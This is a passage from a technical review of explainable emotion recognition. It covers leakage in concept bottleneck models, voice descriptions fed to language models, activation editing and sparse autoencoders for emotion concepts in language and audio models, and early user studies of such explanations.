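Almudévar and colleagues propose the strictest bottleneck. It adds a third term to the loss that penalises a representation for differing from what the concept alone would predict. In the brow example, this would push the values for angry and sad faces together, because both have lowered brows.

On MPI3D, the ordinary concept bottleneck identified the shape of almost every object, but accuracy fell to 24.9% when the model could use only the named concepts. The concepts were too few for the task, so the high accuracy was a sign of leakage. Li and Mahmoud's results on RAF-DB show a similar drop, from 94.40% for the full model to 67.04% for the action units alone.

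The strictest version lost less accuracy on photographs, scoring only 2 to 4 points below the ordinary bottleneck on CIFAR-10, CUB and AwA2. Leakage seems to matter less to accuracy when the concept list covers most of what the task requires. However, the strictest version still retained a lot of extra information on CIFAR-10, so its accuracy there is not a clean measure of what the concepts can achieve alone.

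On CIFAR-10, the ordinary bottleneck, the concept embedding model and the strictest bottleneck all detected the concepts with 84.8% accuracy, so measuring that accuracy would not have revealed these differences.

#### Corrections that make the label worse

Leakage also affects what happens when a user corrects a concept. Most bottleneck models use the sigmoid function to convert an internal score into a probability. No finite score gives a probability of exactly 1, so a user cannot set the score to exactly "present". According to Almudévar and colleagues, researchers usually use the 95th percentile of the scores in the data for "present" and the 5th percentile for "absent".

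In the brow example, suppose the model misses a sad person's lowered brows, gives them a value of 0.1 and predicts "neutral". A user then marks lowered brows as present. If this changes the value to 0.9, the model predicts "angry". The label is still wrong despite the correct edit, because 0.9 means "lowered brows on an angry face". In the image experiments, correcting several concepts sometimes increased the error of ordinary bottleneck models.

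If a model does not respond sensibly to a corrected concept, that is a problem for the EU's right to an explanation as well as for research. Someone who contests a label may point out that the system misjudged her face, but neither she nor the organisation can find out from such a model what the label should have been.

#### The defence of concept embeddings

Li and Mahmoud use trainable concept embeddings, which represent each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single value. They chose this deliberately, arguing that a single value for raised lip corners cannot represent everything that might matter about a smile, and that forcing the model to use one could make it less accurate without benefiting the user. They see the extra information as a richer description of the concept.

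The defence is reasonable for information that describes the movement, but the usual loss does not restrict an embedding to such information. In tests by Almudévar and colleagues, concept embedding models retained more information about the omitted properties than even an ordinary network did on MPI3D and CIFAR-10, though less on Shapes3D. On MPI3D, they also retained more information about a property irrelevant to the task.

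Li and Mahmoud's model reached 94.40% accuracy on RAF-DB when all its parts were trained together (end-to-end) and 89.71% when they were trained in separate steps. End-to-end training encourages the concept embeddings to carry any information that helps predict the emotion, so leakage could explain some or all of the 4.7-point difference, although training the parts together may also improve the model in legitimate ways. The version trained in steps is still about 23 points more accurate than the classifier that uses only action units. However, separate training does not rule out leakage, because networks often retain information they were not trained to keep.

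A more informative test would be to swap the embeddings for raised lip corners between two faces with the same measured action units and see whether the labels change. If the labels often changed, the embeddings would contain information that affects the labels but is missing from the action unit measurements. Comparing faces that also match in age, sex and background would help to identify that information.

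#### Ways to reduce leakage

Moreau and colleagues studied leakage in a model that classifies news articles from an image and a text. The language model Claude 4.5 Sonnet proposed the concepts, and other models measured how strongly each one applied to an article. The model with the concept bottleneck reached 98.1% accuracy, compared with 98.5% for the same network without it. Concepts that the model detected poorly leaked more information about the label than those it detected moderately well or very well. Concepts with more task leakage also shared more unintended information with each other.

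If the same applies to emotion models, the concepts most likely to leak are those that software detects poorly, such as a slight tightening of the eyelids. A model can reduce its label errors by using a poorly detected concept to carry other information that helps predict the label. However, the news study found only a correlation, and its "true" concept values also came from models.

Training in separate steps can reduce leakage but lowers accuracy somewhat. What Moreau and colleagues call independent training is stricter than fitting one part after the other, because it trains *f* on the true concept values instead of the predicted ones. In the brow example, *f* would receive only 1 for lowered brows and 0 for other brows, so it could not learn to treat 0.9 and 0.6 differently. Their own method adds the leakage formula to the loss and squares the difference, so that the loss penalizes losing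 information as well as adding it.

Another option, suggested by Almudévar and colleagues, is to add a separate variable to hold whatever the named concepts leave out. In an emotion classifier, this would at least show the explanation's limits. A user could see how often the label changes when the system ignores this variable, and an organisation could decide not to act on labels that depend on it.

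### Voices described in words

Much less information can leak when the concepts are written out as text. Zhang and Hain use separate programs as *g* and a language model as *f*. Speech recognition produces a transcript, and the acoustics program Praat measures pitch and loudness. Speech rate is the number of words divided by the duration. Five-level descriptions cover the level and variation of pitch, the level and variation of loudness, and speech rate. The language model receives only a phrase such as "very high", so information about an angry tone cannot leak through the difference between 0.9 and 0.6.

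Another program estimates the speaker's age and sex. Its estimates of sex matched the records for more than 95% of utterances on both CREMA-D and IEMOCAP. On CREMA-D, where the actors' ages are known, it chose the correct age band of about ten years for only 35.9% of utterances. An explanation that cites the speaker's age may therefore be wrong about the speaker even when it accurately describes the model's input.

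Zhang and Hain tested the language models Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5-Omni and Llama 3.1, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They ran each model without emotion training (zero-shot) and after fine-tuning it on labelled utterances from the same dataset. The prompt did not explain how the concepts relate to emotions. The table gives macro-F1, the average F1 over all emotions, for Qwen2.5.

| Concepts supplied | CREMA-D, zero-shot | CREMA-D, fine-tuned | IEMOCAP, zero-shot | IEMOCAP, fine-tuned | MELD, zero-shot | MELD, fine-tuned |
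|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 4.26 | 11.74 | 46.11 | 69.90 | 36.16 | 37.20 |
| Voice | 27.88 | 43.03 | 36.49 | 45.49 | 13.77 | 13.51 |
| Transcript and voice | 5.87 | 44.21 | 51.71 | 74.37 | 33.83 | 37.03 |
| Transcript, voice, age and sex | 7.13 | 45.50 | 52.15 | 74.16 | 33.13 | 39.02 |

#### A harmful bias towards the transcript

CREMA-D's fixed sentences reveal almost nothing about how a speaker feels. Given only the transcript, all three models labelled every utterance "neutral". The F1 score was about 26 for neutral and zero for the other five emotions, which gives the average of 4.26.

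With only the voice descriptions, Qwen2.5 scored 27.88 on CREMA-D. Adding the transcript lowered the score to 5.87, and the model again labeled most clips "neutral". It could evidently use the voice descriptions, but it stopped using them when it also had a neutral sentence. Llama 3.1's score fell less, from 25.01 to 16.80.

After fine-tuning, adding the transcript raised scores instead of lowering them. Llama 3.1 scored 41.87 with the voice descriptions alone and 45.10 with the transcript added, and the other two models improved slightly. Although the sentences were neutral, they may have helped the models interpret speech rate, which is measured in words per second and so depends on word length. A model given the sentence could judge whether the speaker was unusually fast for those words. Some of the improvement could be chance, since Qwen2.5 gained only 1.2 points and the standard deviation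 between training runs was as high as 3.6 points.

The same bias does no harm on IEMOCAP, because the words there change with the emotion. Adding the voice descriptions to the transcript raised Qwen2.5's score before and after fine-tuning. With the transcript alone, fine-tuning raised the score from 46.11 to 69.90. Some of this gain may come from familiarity with the scripts. If different pairs of actors performed the same scene, a model could learn which lines they tend to say angrily. Testing on new scripts, rather than just new actors, would keep this from inflating the score.

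The reversal on CREMA-D shows that a list of concepts does not by itself explain a label. The zero-shot and fine-tuned models received identical descriptions of an utterance but used them very differently. A researcher has to change the concepts to find out which ones affected a label.

#### Fast speech and the label "neutral"

Zhang and Hain removed one voice description at a time from the fine-tuned models' prompts. On CREMA-D, removing speech rate turned 48% of all "neutral" predictions into "disgust". All the changed predictions were for utterances in the two fastest speech-rate levels. The models had learned that fast speech distinguishes neutral utterances from disgusted ones. This fits the recordings, where 29% of disgusted utterances but only 6.5% of neutral ones are in the slowest level.

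This result is clearer than any TCAV score in the 2022 study because it identifies the concept, the original label, the new label and the utterances affected. It also explains to a speaker whose label changes that the model labelled the utterance neutral partly because it was fast.

The models' fine-tuning examples always included a speech rate, so prompts without one may have been unusual for them. Some labels could therefore have changed because of the unfamiliar format and not because of the missing information. This was probably not the main cause, because it should have changed the labels of moderate-speed utterances as often as those of fast ones, and few moderate-speed labels changed. The models seem to have treated a missing rate much like an average one. Replacing "very fast" with "moderate" would be a good check, since it keeps the usual format.

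On IEMOCAP, removing the loudness level changed 6% of the "sad" predictions to "neutral", all for speech at the two quietest levels. It also changed some "angry" and "happy" predictions to "neutral", all for speech at the loudest levels. The models had learned to associate quiet speech with sadness and loud speech with anger or happiness.

On MELD, removing the loudness level hardly changed the macro-F1, but 7% of the "happy" predictions became "neutral" and some "neutral" predictions became "happy". An average score can hide such changes. If removing a concept makes seven labels wrong and corrects seven others, 14 labels change but accuracy stays the same.

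#### The gap to direct audio

Qwen2.5-Omni also accepts sound, so Zhang and Hain could compare the concept descriptions with the recordings themselves. They used the best combination of concepts for each dataset.

| Input | CREMA-D | IEMOCAP | MELD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts, zero-shot | 24.24 | 51.99 | 33.40 |
| Audio, zero-shot | 54.95 | 69.32 | 34.91 |
| Concepts, fine-tuned | 45.57 | 74.97 | 38.48 |
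| Audio, fine-tuned | 78.67 | 82.66 | 41.07 |

After fine-tuning, the gap is 33 points on CREMA-D, 8 on IEMOCAP and 3 on MELD. It is largest where only the voice reveals the emotion. Fine-tuning is probably not the main reason for the gap, which was already 31 points on CREMA-D without it. But fine-tuning on audio could still give audio an unfair advantage, because it also adjusts the parts of the model that process sound.

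The descriptions omit a lot. They give the average pitch of an utterance in one word, but not whether the pitch rose or fell, which helps distinguish happy speech from irritated speech. The list also lacks voice quality, such as breathiness or shrillness. Adding these properties would be an obvious next step, and the remaining gap would indicate how much emotional information in the voice the list still lacks.

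Li and Mahmoud's face model is accurate, but part of its accuracy comes from information that its explanations do not name. Zhang and Hain's voice model bases its decisions on text that anyone can read, but it is much less accurate when the words do not reveal the emotion. The face model might be the better choice for a film search engine. Decisions about a patient or an employee would be easier to contest if they came from the voice model, but its frequent errors are a good reason not to use it for such decisions at all.

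### Cues alongside a recording

One compromise is to give a model both the recording and a description of it. In *Why Tell an Audio Language Model What It Can Already Hear?*, Tsangko, Triantafyllopoulos and Schuller (2026) tested whether audio language models use such descriptions. They used standard acoustic measurements, without the emotion labels, to describe each recording's energy, pitch, brightness, dynamics, formants (the resonances of the vocal tract) and voice quality. For pitch and formants on IEMOCAP, they calculated separate levels for men and women, which avoids the main fault of the 250 Hz threshold in the 2022 study.

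They then changed the cues but kept the recording the same. The table shows the results for the model Audio Flamingo 3 on 5,531 utterances from IEMOCAP, covering four emotions. The score is the share of each emotion's utterances that the model labels correctly, averaged across the four emotions, so guessing would give about .25.

| Cues in the prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| None | .754 |
| Correct cues | .776 |
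| Cues from another utterance | .760 |
| Random cues | .759 |
| Contradictory cues | .758 |

In tests by Tsangko and colleagues, correct cues raised the score by .022, compared with only about .006 for cues from a different utterance. Most of the gain therefore came from the content of the cues rather than their presence in the prompt. The score also fell steadily as more of the correct cues were replaced with random ones.

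Contradictory cues did surprisingly little harm. Tsangko and colleagues created them by reversing each scale, so that "very low" became "very high". The middle of the five levels stayed the same, and it contains about a fifth of the utterances, so about a fifth of the cues on these scales were still correct. But even with mostly false descriptions, the score was slightly higher than with audio alone, so the model relied mainly on the recording.

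This result is good for robustness, but it makes the cues unreliable as explanations. The model also receives the recording directly, so the named cues are not a bottleneck. If an audio model receives the cue "pitch: very high" and labels the speaker "angry", the cue may have had no effect on the label. An application that showed users these cues as the reasons for its decisions would often mislead them.

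Correct cues help even though they contain almost nothing that is not already in the recording, and Tsangko and colleagues conclude that the models do not fully use their input. Qwen2.5-Omni, the weaker of the two models on IEMOCAP, gained more from the cues, improving from .541 to .582. Zhang and Hain report a higher score for Qwen2.5-Omni on IEMOCAP audio, a macro-F1 of 69.32. They use a different measure, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the wording of the prompt may matter more than the cues.

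The gains were less useful on FAU-Aibo, which contains recordings of German children aged 6 to 10 talking to a robot. Audio Flamingo 3 improved only from .253 to .269 on the test recordings. That is still close to the .20 expected from guessing among five labels, so the cues can hardly explain the model's decisions.

#### Naming what a heat map highlights

Nasr and colleagues also add named cues to a model that receives the recording, but only after the model has made its prediction. They measure loudness and pitch in the five 0.15-second windows that a heat map ranks highest. These measurements describe a highlighted patch of a spectrogram in terms that a listener can understand.

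The researchers compared the highlighted windows with the whole clip to check whether the windows were distinctive. In correctly classified angry clips, the windows were louder by 0.43 sones on average, as one would expect if the classifier used loudness to recognise anger. But their pitch was 2.55 semitones lower, although high pitch is supposed to indicate anger. In sad clips, the highlighted windows were very slightly louder than the whole clip, although theory predicts that they should be quieter.

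The description also depends on the heat map method, so a user could receive different explanations of the same prediction. Concept Relevance Propagation traces the prediction back through the network, while occlusion sensitivity covers small patches of the spectrogram and measures how far the predicted probability falls. For happy clips, the average pitch value in the windows was 20.44 semitones above the reference note with the first method and 11.87 with the second.

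Like the tests on bottleneck models, occlusion sensitivity removes something from the input. Covering a patch removes its loudness, pitch and voice quality together, so a fall in probability does not show which of them the classifier used. A researcher could instead lower the volume of the highlighted windows without changing their pitch, then raise the pitch without changing the volume.

### The same concepts in different datasets

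Removing a concept had very different effects in the three datasets. For Qwen2.5, for example, removing speech rate had the largest effect on CREMA-D, but removing loudness had the largest effect on IEMOCAP. Mostly the same levels of a concept caused the changes in all three language models. This suggests that the differences between datasets come mainly from the recordings and not from the model, although the evidence is weaker because Qwen2.5-Omni derives from Qwen2.5.

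Some of the differences come from the label list. The IEMOCAP experiment used four emotions, which did not include disgust, so removing speech rate could never change a prediction from "neutral" to "disgust" there, even if the models treated fast speech the same way. Comparing datasets fairly requires models fine-tuned on a shared list, such as happy, sad, angry and neutral.

The meanings of the concepts also change between datasets, because Zhang and Hain calculate the five levels separately for each one. "Very fast" means fast compared with the other utterances in the same dataset, so a speech rate that counts as very fast among CREMA-D's short sentences might be moderate in a television argument. Fixed boundaries would give each level the same meaning everywhere, but most utterances in some datasets might then fall into one or two levels. Testing both would show how much of the instability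 comes from the boundaries.

The link between fast speech and neutrality seems particularly unlikely to hold outside CREMA-D. In the recordings by Quinto and colleagues, irritated and fearful speech was faster than neutral speech. Perhaps CREMA-D's actors read the sentences quickly when they had no emotion to convey. A model that learned this link could label people as neutral when they are speaking quickly out of fear. The association between quiet speech and sadness on IEMOCAP is more likely to hold elsewhere, since the earlier recordings show it too.

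Heat maps lead to similar problems. Nasr and colleagues also tested a classifier on TESS, which contains 2,800 utterances by two actresses. In correctly classified clips, the highlighted windows were louder for fear than for any other emotion. With the same heat map method on CREMA-D, the highlighted windows were quieter for fear than for neutral speech. The TESS classifier was right 99% of the time, but it was trained and tested on the same two actresses, so its accuracy is weak evidence of how well it would work on new speakers.

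MELD's emotions also have nearly the same average pitch, loudness and speech rate. Even happiness and disgust, the two emotions that differ most in speech rate, are only 0.7 of a level apart. The models therefore had little basis for learning general rules about these properties, although some individual labels still depended on loudness. The voice may still carry emotion in television dialogue, because averages over a whole utterance may miss a sigh or a stressed word, and fine-tuned audio scored slightly higher than the concepts on MELD.

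A stronger test would be to fine-tune a bottleneck model on one dataset, apply it to another and repeat the removals there. If removing speech rate from a model trained on CREMA-D changed many of its "neutral" predictions on MELD to "disgust", the model would have applied a rule about fast speech that it learned from CREMA-D to dialogue where the rule does not hold. Its accuracy on MELD would probably be poor, but the researcher would know that speech rate was responsible and could remove it or retrain the model with recordings in which neutral speakers are not unusually fast.

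## Changing emotion concepts inside language and speech models

BC-LSTM carries context from one utterance to the next through recurrent layers. Most newer language and speech models are transformers, which have no recurrent layers. A transformer splits its input into short pieces called tokens and computes an activation for every token at every layer. Units called attention heads copy information between tokens, and each layer adds its results to the previous layer's activation.

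The vector method needs few changes. Researchers ask the model which emotion a text expresses and record the activation at the last token of the prompt, from which the model predicts its answer. Each text gives one row of numbers per layer, as each utterance did in BC-LSTM. The score for "anger" is the raw score the model assigns to the word "anger" as the next token. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) traces the search for emotion inside networks back to a "sentiment neuron" that researchers reported in LSTMs in 2017.

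### Adding and removing a direction

If a linear classifier can read anger from an activation, the activation correlates with anger, but the model may never use that information. An edit tests whether it does. The researcher changes the activation, runs the rest of the model as usual and checks whether the label changes. Nothing else differs between the two runs, so the edit must have caused any change. There are three common edits:

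- **Adding a direction.** The activation *a* becomes *a* + β*v*, where *v* is a concept vector of length 1 and β sets the strength.
- **Removing a direction.** The activation becomes *a* − (*v*·*a*)*v*, the full-strength version of a formula in *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2026). With *v* = (0.6, 0.8), the activation (4, 1) becomes (2.08, -1.56), whose dot product with *v* is zero.
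- **Patching.** The researcher replaces the activation with one from another input. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) also lists averages, zeros and noise as replacements.

Unlike TCAV's tiny steps, an edit can be large enough to change the label, but it can then produce an activation that no real input would. Neither TCAV nor editing tests whether the vector represents the concept it is named after. Edits along random directions provide a control for the general damage that any edit might do.

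*Represented but Ignored* (Peng and Nuchged, 2026) shows both the value and the limits of such edits. Peng and Nuchged tested four audio-language models on recordings of the same or nearly the same words spoken in different ways. On the VESUS recordings, a late layer of Audio Flamingo 3 contained 1.55 of the 2 bits needed to identify one of four emotions, but the model recognised the emotion in only 57% of the clips, averaged over the emotions. This fits the finding by Tsangko and colleagues that such models do not fully use the audio they are given.

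Peng and Nuchged then subtracted the average activation of one class from that of another and added multiples of the difference to each clip's activation. This shifted the models' answers in the expected direction in all 18 combinations of model and task. The tasks included telling questions from statements. On CREMA-D, the share of angry clips that Qwen2.5-Omni labelled "angry" rose from 37% to 100%.

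However, strong edits also changed the model's answer for some clips of the opposite class, as expected when every clip receives the same vector. If the rest of the network were linear, the edit would raise every clip's "angry" score by the same amount, which is the same as lowering the threshold for "angry". The experiment shows that the direction influences the answer, but the edit does not make the model better at telling angry clips from neutral ones.

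### Appraisals in language models

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) looked for appraisals in ten models from the Llama, Gemma, OLMo, Phi and Mistral families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Appraisals are the evaluations of an event that appraisal theory treats as the source of emotions.

The texts came from crowd-enVENT, a set of 6,800 short event descriptions. Each writer described an event that had made them feel one of 13 emotions (including "neutral") and rated it on a list of appraisals, mostly from 1 to 5. For example, "I baked a delicious strawberry cobbler" is labeled "pride" and rated 5 for pleasantness and 1 for other people's responsibility.

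Human readers correctly identify the writer's emotion about half the time, and the models did so about 40% of the time or more. Tak and colleagues analysed only the texts that each model labelled correctly, at least 2,700 per model, so their results do not explain the models' mistakes.

#### Where emotion becomes readable

Linear classifiers identified the emotion more accurately with each layer up to the middle of all ten models, and improved little after that. In the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, accuracy levelled off at layer 10 of 16. In the early layers, a small nonlinear classifier did much better than a linear one, so some of the emotion information was already present there in a form that no single direction captures.

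Patching pointed to the same layers. Tak and colleagues copied activations from the model's run on a text with one emotion into its run on a text with another. Patching only the output of the attention heads transferred the emotion mainly in layers 9 to 11 of Llama 3.2 1B. These heads seem to collect emotional information from the text and copy it to the last token. As a control, they asked the model for the first word of the text instead of the emotion, and the final layers mattered most.

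#### Appraisal vectors

Instead of sorting texts into positive and negative examples, Tak and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts the writer's rating *r* from the activation:

predicted *r* = *v*·*a* + *b*

The weights *v* serve as the appraisal vector. A regression uses the whole scale, so nobody has to decide whether an event rated 3 counts as pleasant.

They compared these vectors with the weights of their emotion classifiers. The angles between the two matched the writers' ratings, which link anger, for example, to low pleasantness and high responsibility of others. The match was strongest in early layers and almost disappeared by the last one, although regressions could still predict the ratings there. The late layers apparently still contain the appraisals, but the emotion classifiers no longer rely on the same directions.

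Next, they added and subtracted appraisal vectors at layer 9 of Llama 3.2 1B, the only model they edited in this way.

| Edit | Labels that became more common |
|---|---|
| More pleasant | Joy, pride |
| Less pleasant | Sadness, guilt, anger |
| Others more responsible | Anger |
| Others less responsible | Guilt |
| More pleasant, others less responsible | Pride (joy disappeared) |
| Less pleasant, others less responsible | Guilt, fear (anger disappeared) |

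All these results agree with appraisal theory. The same edits had implausible effects in early layers, where raising pleasantness made joy and pride less common. They had little effect in late layers, as expected if the answer no longer depended on those directions.

Tak and colleagues acknowledge that appraisals may only correlate with emotions inside the model. The edits show that the vectors affect the label, but the vectors may partly encode the emotions themselves. Most pleasant events in the data are labelled with pleasant emotions, so a pleasantness vector probably points partly towards "joy". As with the face concept in the 2022 study, a researcher could address this by fitting the responsibility vector only to angry texts, comparing those in which the writer blamed someone else with those in which the writer did not. The researcher could then test whether the vector still separates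 anger from guilt.

Before each edit, Tak and colleagues also subtracted the part of the appraisal vector being edited that lay along the other appraisal vectors. This keeps the other predicted ratings constant, but it can overcorrect, as in the example of pitch and loudness.

#### Appraisal compared with polarity

Polarity is easier to find in a language model than appraisals are. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) describes pairs of sentences such as "This movie was great" and "This movie was terrible", and replaces only the part of an activation along one sentiment direction. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, such directions classified words as positive or negative with about 80% accuracy. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2* (2025), a linear classifier on the final layer identified the polarity of sentences with 95% accuracy.

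Appraisals explain more than polarity does. Lowering pleasantness, the appraisal closest to polarity, makes sadness, guilt and anger more common. Changing responsibility as well separates anger from guilt, which polarity cannot do. Pleasantness also describes the event rather than the wording. "A housemate came at me with a knife" contains no adjective, so TextBlob would probably score it as 0, but its writer gave it the lowest pleasantness rating.

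The disadvantage is that the ratings are expensive. A language model could supply them, but *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) cites evidence that models predict some appraisals more accurately than others, and that they predict an outsider's judgement better than that of the person who experienced the event. Appraisal vectors from crowd-enVENT may also work poorly on dialogue, because the crowd-enVENT writers describe what happened, while a speaker in IEMOCAP who says a line such as "I'm fine" is only reacting to it.

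### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can find candidate concepts in activations without labelled examples. The method assumes that a layer represents more concepts than it has numbers. For example, a layer with two numbers might represent three concepts by the directions (1, 0), (-0.5, 0.87) and (-0.5, -0.87). An input that contains only the second concept, at strength 2, gives the activation (-1, 1.74). Neither number corresponds to the concept, but an SAE with three features could describe the activation as (0, 2, 0).

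An SAE is a small network with two steps. Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026), in *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?*, give the standard form:

*z* = ReLU(*W*₁*a* + *b*₁)

reconstructed *a* = *W*₂*z* + *b*₂

The list *z* contains the strengths of the features and is much longer than *a*. Training minimises

(reconstruction error)² + β × (sum of the feature strengths)

The second term pushes most strengths to zero, so each input activates only a few features. Each column of *W*₂ is a direction in the layer, which a researcher can use like a concept vector. To name it, someone must examine the inputs that activate it most. *Position* (2025) defines a feature as interpretable only if its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept.

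#### Fear, disgust and surprise

Shu and colleagues used SAEs to study why language models recognise some emotions better than others. They gave seven Gemma and Llama models 9,870 texts, mostly short descriptions of experiences, which their writers had labelled with one of six emotions. For each emotion, they selected features that were especially active on texts with that label, set each feature to zero and measured the change in the emotion's raw score. They kept the features that mainly affected particular emotions, about 250 per model.

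The table gives their averages. The F1 scores for anger, fear and joy are calculated from their results for the seven models.

| Emotion | Features | Effect of one feature on the raw score | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | 56 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Fear | 34 | 1.04 | 0.75 |
| Sadness | 56 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| Anger | 40 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Disgust | 72 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Surprise | 34 | 1.10 | 0.32 |

Fear depends on a few strong features and disgust on many weak ones, which Shu and colleagues argue helps explain why models are worse at disgust. The number and strength of features cannot be the main explanation for performance on all six emotions, because surprise matches fear on both but has the lowest F1 of all, and sadness has many weak features but a high F1.

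Confusion between emotions explains more. Disgust and anger features tend to be active on the same texts (a correlation of 0.48), as do surprise and joy features (0.30).

Three causal tests support the difference between fear and disgust:

- **Removal.** Setting all of an emotion's features in one layer to zero changed up to about 80% of the correct labels in late layers of Gemma-2-9B, but fewer than 20% in the earliest layers with such features. Across models, fear was the most affected emotion and disgust the least.
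- **Patching.** Copying fear features into other texts often changed the label to "fear". Copying disgust features often changed it to "anger".
- **Restoration.** After removing the features in one layer, Shu and colleagues restored those in the next relevant layer to their normal values. This recovered 73% to 105% of the lost score for fear and 51% to 75% for disgust, so part of the emotional information passes from one group of features to the next.

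They also trained one multiplier per feature to improve the labels. F1 rose from 0.42 to 0.68 for disgust and from 0.32 to 0.47 for surprise, with smaller gains on two other datasets. The gain was about as large after they removed texts with telltale words and balanced the labels, so those words do not explain it.

The improvement doesn't prove that weak features caused the mistakes. If a model favours "anger" over "disgust", adding a fixed amount to every "disgust" score might help as much, so testing this would be a useful control. Some of the predictions counted as mistakes may also be correct. As Shu and colleagues point out, a person who reports disgust may be angry as well, but the dataset allows only one label.

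### Emotion in speech models

In *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026) edited individual neurons instead of SAE features. They used IEMOCAP, MELD and a set of podcast recordings to look for neurons in Qwen2.5-Omni, Kimi-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3 that are active unusually often or rarely for one emotion. They then switched off 0.5% of the neurons.

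Switching off the neurons selected by the two best methods lowered accuracy on the chosen emotion by about 12 to 15 percentage points and changed accuracy on the others by less than 2 on average. Switching off random neurons had almost no effect. A poorer method, which selected the neurons most often active for an emotion, cut Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy by about 35 points on the chosen emotion and on all the others. Without the comparison between emotions, this general damage could have looked like strong evidence for emotion neurons.

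Although these neurons affect the label, they do not explain it. Zhao and colleagues selected "anger neurons" using the label "anger", so we cannot tell from the name whether the neurons respond to loudness, pitch or angry words.

Peng and Nuchged come closer to an explanation. They trained SAEs on their four audio models and found that 33 to 102 features accounted for 95% of the estimated effect on the answer. They then correlated the top features with acoustic measurements they had not used to select them. On CREMA-D, some features in Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3 correlated with vocal energy at 0.51 to 0.73, which suggests that these models use something like loudness. In Phi-4, no correlation exceeded 0.29. Peng and Nuchged call the correlations descriptive because they chose the measurements by hand and did not correct for multiple tests.

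#### AudioSAE

*AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs on every layer of two speech models: Whisper, which transcribes speech, and HuBERT, which learns from recordings by predicting masked sections. Each SAE had 6,144 features and learned from about 2,800 hours of speech, music and other sounds.

They report that over half of the features recur when training starts from a different random seed, meaning that the second SAE has a feature active at mostly the same moments. For HuBERT on read speech, the share was 7% in layer 1, 29% in layer 4, 48% in layer 7, 70% in layer 10 and 51% in layer 12. The claim therefore holds only for the later layers, and in layer 12 the share was only 30% on environmental sounds. A researcher who names a feature from one SAE should check that it appears in another.

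Aparin and colleagues also report that erasing a concept requires removing 19% to 27% of the features, but they tested this on spoken vowels, not emotions. They removed features starting with those that best distinguished the letter "A", and retrained a classifier each time. After they removed 19%, the classifier could hardly recognise "A", but it still recognised the other vowels until they had removed more than 27%. Removing 3% to 6% was enough when the classifier was trained with standard regularisation, which limits how closely it can fit its training data.

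The evidence on emotion is more limited. A classifier could identify five acted emotions from the features, but it took 500 to 3,000 features to capture most of the information for such tasks. Erasing complex traits took about 2,000, a third of the total. These counts are consistent with the small numbers in language models because the tests differ. Shu and colleagues counted the features needed to change a model's own answer, while Aparin and colleagues counted those they had to remove before a newly trained classifier could no longer find the information.

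AudioSAE finds features in Whisper and HuBERT that an emotion classifier could well depend on, including features for laughter, sighs and whispering. It cannot show whether a classifier does depend on them, because neither model outputs emotion labels. The next step would be to train an emotion classifier on HuBERT's activations, switch off the laughter feature and count how many "happy" labels change.

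### Chosen and discovered concepts

A researcher who chooses a concept in advance settles the question before seeing the results. If a test of responsibility fails and the vector is sound, the failure is informative. But the test covers only what the researcher thought of. A researcher who treated "disgust" as a single concept would have missed that, in some models, its features fall into two groups, one for spoiled food and bad table manners and one for cruel or indecent behaviour. Shu and colleagues found these groups by clustering the features and reading the texts that activated them most.

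Discovered features can reveal such distinctions, but they are hard to name reliably. Aparin and colleagues named theirs automatically with an audio captioning program and a language model, which described a feature for the sound "ba" as "a man is speaking". A human listener would probably do better, but may also see a pattern in a few examples that does not hold for the rest.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) combine the approaches in *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*. For each of 26 emotions, they took words that people associate with it and collected the SAE features those words activate in a language model. The main dimensions of the resulting feature sets correlated with valence and arousal, although nobody had built these into the features. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) also reports that psychologically meaningful dimensions appear in language models without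 supervision, so the concepts psychologists chose are probably fairly close to those the models learn.

The word lists are not very selective, however. For English, they gave Wu and colleagues 8,249 features, about half of those in that layer. Many of these must respond to words in general, and only editing the features could show which ones affect an emotion label.

Discovery is most useful for suggesting concepts, which researchers can then test as if they had chosen them in advance. If an SAE feature seems to detect sighs, a researcher could collect recordings with and without sighs, matched for speaker and emotion label, and check whether the feature separates them. Removing the feature's direction from an emotion classifier would then show whether the "sad" labels depend on it. If the feature fails to separate the recordings but removing it still changes the labels, the classifier uses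 something the researcher has not yet named.

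## Studies of people who read or hear the explanations

Asokan and colleagues call their concepts human-understandable, but they tested only how accurately linear classifiers could detect the concepts, not whether people understood them. Skipping tests with people is common. Johnson and colleagues reviewed 29 papers in 2023 and found that only four teams included users in their evaluation, and only one tested its explanations quantitatively without users. Many only discussed a few examples. Johnson and colleagues later reviewed 65 papers, and lead author David Johnson still found evaluation lacking. He says in *Assessing Mental Health with AI*, an interview published by the German research centre TRR 318, that designers have no clear information about which explanations work best.

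Some user studies test whether people can name a concept, for example by agreeing that a set of recordings are all high-pitched. Others test whether people can predict the model's output, including its mistakes, or whether they trust the model when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong. People can pass one of these tests and fail another. A listener can recognise high pitch without knowing whether it makes the model answer "angry" or "excited". A user who notices that the model labels every shout "angry" can predict its output well without knowing which of the shouting people are angry.

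### Naming a concept by ear

In *Concept-based Explanations for Music Emotion Recognition*, Szojak and Praher (2025) tested whether listeners could name concepts extracted from a network without labelled examples. The network sorts 30-second pieces of music into four classes, which correspond to happiness, anxiety, depression and contentment, with about 73% accuracy.

The experiment covered ten concepts, two from each of the network's five convolutional layers. For each concept, Szojak and Praher chose the three pieces in which it was strongest on average and the one in which it was weakest, called the intruder. They cut a ten-second excerpt from each piece, taken where the concept was strongest in the first three and weakest in the intruder. Thirteen listeners, who had all learned an instrument, tried to pick out the intruder and then described what the other three excerpts had in common.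 The listeners did not know that the network predicted emotions.

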